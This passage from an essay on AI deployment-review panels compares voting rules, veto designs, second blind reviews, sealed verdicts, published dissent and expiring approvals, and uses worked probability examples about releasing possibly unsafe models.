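A panel can avoid some of these problems by letting members express doubt without vetoing a proposal. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) showed that majority rule with an explicit veto is better than the usual unanimity rules. Under ordinary unanimity, a member can't express even a mild doubt without blocking the proposal. If the veto is separate, that member can vote no, and the proposal still passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. The same researchers reported in a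 World Economic Forum article (2015) that laboratory experiments strongly supported a similar rule, which lets doubtful members abstain without blocking.

In our example, suppose each evaluator finds a flaw that justifies a veto in 20% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones, and raises an ordinary flag on another 50% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones. The panel blocks a model if it gets one veto or three ordinary flags. This rule approves 9.0% of unsafe models and blocks 9.8% of safe ones. If approving an unsafe model counts as 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the weighted total of mistakes is 184, compared with 218 for the best rule that only counts flags. The improvement depends on members saving the veto for strong evidence, so a panel should require a written reason for each veto that others can check.

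### Matching the response to the disagreement

Counting votes is often the wrong way to use a panel because it treats all objections alike. One evaluator may flag a model because of a vague feeling that the safeguards are weak, while another has found that the monitoring doesn't cover one of the ways customers can access the model. A panel should ask why its members disagree before it counts their votes. The NeurIPS chairs found that some disagreements are only about how lenient to be near the threshold, some are about values, and some arise because one side has found a real problem.

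If the evaluators cite the same findings but give slightly different ratings, the difference is probably noise, and the panel can average the ratings. The panel can test whether it is noise by asking the evaluators to rate part of the case again a few weeks later without their notes. If their new ratings differ from their old ones by as much as they differ from their colleagues' ratings, more debate is unlikely to help.

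When panel members disagree about something testable, the developer should test it. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber abilities. It first said that Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level, then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before deciding that the model had reached it.

An imperfect test can settle a close case. Suppose two of our five evaluators flag a model, so the chance that it is unsafe is 3.3%. The developer runs a new test that fails 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.4%. If it fails, the chance rises to 23%. If approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the panel should approve the model if it passes and block it if it fails.

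The members should agree beforehand on which test to run and what each result would mean. Otherwise, those who expected a different result can find fault with the test afterwards. The developer must also report every run, because an unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing any single run has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs.

When only one member finds a flaw, the others' approval is weak evidence against it, since they may not have looked in the same place. The panel should investigate the objection rather than vote on it. An evaluator who did not raise the objection should try to confirm the flaw, and the developer should respond in writing. The panel should keep the model blocked in the meantime.

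A careful person's objection can still be wrong, though. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who has studied grant review, told Lab Manager that one negative word can often sway a panel. According to the article, a single objection can kill a proposal whether or not the objection is legitimate. A deployment panel should therefore set a deadline for confirming or answering the objection. If nobody can do either by then, the panel should count it as one flag among the others and explain what remains unknown.

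When two committees reviewed the same paper, NeurIPS accepted it if either committee did, unless the other found a fatal flaw. This rule distinguished a committee that was less enthusiastic from one that had found a disqualifying error. A deployment panel could make the same distinction but with the opposite default, keeping the model blocked while members disagree about whether a flaw is fatal.

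Two evaluators can agree that a model has a 3.3% chance of being unsafe and still disagree about releasing it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. The panel should approve the model if releasing an unsafe one would be 20 times as bad as withholding a safe one, but not if it would be 100 times as bad. No test will show which ratio is right, and expertise in biology or computer security doesn't entitle anyone to choose it for everybody else.

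People with the authority to accept the risk should decide how disagreement will affect the decision before the panel sees a model. For a risk mainly to the company, that could be its board. For a risk to the public, elected governments and regulators have a better claim to decide, because the company gets most of the benefit of a release and other people may bear most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar question when they ask whether a vote should include everyone an action affects or only those able to take it.

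Current laws do not set such a ratio, and developers can't wait until they do. A board could still publish the standard it uses and apply it to every model. If a new dispute over acceptable risk arises during a review, the panel should give the board its estimate of the risk and a clear account of the dispute. If the evaluators settled the dispute by majority vote, they would be presenting a choice about values as a technical finding.

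These categories overlap, and members may not know why they disagree. For example, a member who dislikes the level of risk may look harder for technical flaws. If the panel asks members separately how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable, it will identify many of these cases, but not all.

### Limited releases and approvals that expire

A panel can approve a model for a small group of vetted customers, or require extra monitoring, instead of choosing between full approval and refusal. These conditions have drawbacks too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That may still be a much smaller drawback than withholding a useful model.

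Whether a limited release is a good compromise depends on what it can reveal. For the model with two flags, if approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the expected loss is equivalent to 3.3 false refusals for full release and 0.97 for blocking. Suppose a limited release exposes the public to 5% of the harm that an unsafe model would cause, and delaying full release of a safe model is a fifth as bad as blocking it.

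If the trial exposes 90% of unsafe models before full release, its expected loss is 0.67, which is lower than for blocking. If it exposes only half, the expected loss is 1.9, about twice that of blocking. In this example, a trial has to expose more than about 80% of unsafe models to be better than blocking.

A limited release could plausibly reveal frequent problems, such as jailbreaks that ordinary users discover. It is much less likely to reveal a one-in-a-million failure, or misbehavior that begins only when a model has more access. The release must also be reversible. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Internal use doesn't guarantee containment either, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

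Approvals can also expire, for example after six months or whenever the developer gives the model new tools. The developer then has to make the case for continued use, so panel members don't have to campaign to withdraw a popular product. If the panel can't agree on renewal, the model should return to its previous, more restricted use. This resembles the fallback rules in the proposal for AI chips and makes losing a vote less drastic for either side.

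Six months without a noticeable incident should not reassure the panel much. Suppose 30% of unsafe models would cause one in that time, and safe models would cause none. If our two-flag model causes none, the chance that it is unsafe falls only from 3.3% to 2.3%. Renewal should therefore require new tests or an updated safety case. Renewals could also become automatic once many customers depend on the model, so the panel should set the conditions for renewal at the start.

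### A second blind panel

Two flags out of five is a close result at a cost ratio of 100, and a second panel can help to resolve it. Its members should get the same evidence without knowing how the first panel voted. Suppose the first panel approves a model with no flags or one, blocks it with three or more, and sends it to a second panel of five if there are exactly two. The second panel approves the model if at most one member flags it:

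| Rule | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked | Cost at 100 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One panel, block on two flags | 3.1% | 26.3% | 403 |
| Second panel when there are exactly two flags | 3.5% | 11.2% | 280 |

A second review cuts the cost of the panel's mistakes by about 30%, and only one model in five needs it. Most of the benefit comes from approving safe models that the first panel would have blocked. The second panel's fees and the delay would reduce the saving, as would any mistakes that both panels tend to make.

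This differs from letting a developer resubmit until a panel approves, because the rule sets in advance which cases get a second review, allows only one, and still counts the first panel's flags. A model that reaches the second panel needs at least seven approvals out of ten. The developer should also send a random sample of clear approvals to a second panel. Otherwise, second reviews would cover only close cases, and the developer would not learn how often two panels disagree on models that looked safe.

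### Sealed verdicts and published dissent

Whatever the voting rule, evaluators should submit sealed verdicts before they talk, and the panel should record why any verdict later changes. If five evaluators independently flag a problem and only one still does after a meeting, whoever makes the decision should know whether the others were swayed by a new fact or by a confident colleague.

Unanimity is especially hard to interpret if somebody may have put pressure on the panel. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict in a capital case acquitted the accused. Dewan argues that a ruler who controls a court will usually get a unanimous conviction, whereas independent judges rarely all agree. A single dissent is therefore a sign that the ruler did not control the court.

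Any pressure on a deployment panel is likely to be towards approval. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer controls our panel, in which case all five members approve any model. The chance that a model is unsafe is then 1.3% after a unanimous approval, compared with 0.36% after a four-to-one vote to approve. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than a four-to-one vote whenever the chance of control is above about 2%.

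An outside body should check some unanimous approvals, and the developer should not appoint the evaluators. This makes more sense than copying the Sanhedrin's rule and refusing every model that gets unanimous approval. That rule would also block the models that most clearly deserve release, and a developer that knew about it could try to arrange a token objection. Dewan also notes that the Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first so that they could not defer to senior ones. Sealed verdicts prevent deference more thoroughly, because no evaluator hears another's verdict before voting.

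Publishing dissent would let outsiders see how close a decision was and which claims the evaluators doubted. Later panels could check whether those doubts proved correct, and over several years the record might show which evaluators deserve more trust. The developer would also find it harder to describe a three-to-two approval as a clear finding of safety.

Publishing panel members' objections can make them more cautious about dissenting, or tempt them to write for an outside audience. Some objections also describe weaknesses that attackers could use. A reasonable compromise is to publish the vote count and an unnamed summary of each side's reasons with the decision, and to release sensitive details once the developer has fixed the problem. The full record should go immediately to the board and any regulator with authority over the model.

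### Why a lottery is the wrong way to break a tie

Expert judgment may be so noisy in close cases that a panel would lose little by drawing lots, and some researchers propose this for grants. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed data on 102,740 projects that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. According to Lab Manager, they found that reviewers could tell very good proposals from very bad ones, but that review scores barely predicted which of the top 20% of projects would produce the most-cited research. They suggested that reviewers pick out the best proposals and a lottery then decide which of those get money.

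Choosing between near-equal grant proposals by lottery is reasonable. An agency can't fund every good proposal, and a lottery saves time and prevents favouritism. If it picks the slightly worse of two good projects, little is lost. The evidence is limited, because citations are a poor measure of a project's value and nobody can see what the rejected projects would have achieved, but a wrong choice would rarely hurt anyone.

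A deployment panel has no fixed number of approvals to allocate, and its two possible mistakes differ greatly in severity. If a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong approval as a loss of 100, the expected loss for the model with two flags is 3.3 if the panel approves it and 0.97 if the panel refuses it. Deciding by coin toss gives the average of the two, about 2.1. A coin toss can never do better than the option with the lower expected loss, and it does equally well only when approval and refusal have the same expected loss.

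Even then, the panel can usually do something more useful than toss a coin, such as order a test or convene a second panel. A lottery would also reward persistence, since a developer that entered the same model five times would have a 97% chance of winning at least once. And after a disaster, nobody could give the victims a reason for the approval.

Random choice is more useful for selecting the evaluators. If an independent body draws each panel by lot from a pool of qualified people, and makes sure the panel covers the necessary specialisms, the developer can't choose members it expects to be lenient.
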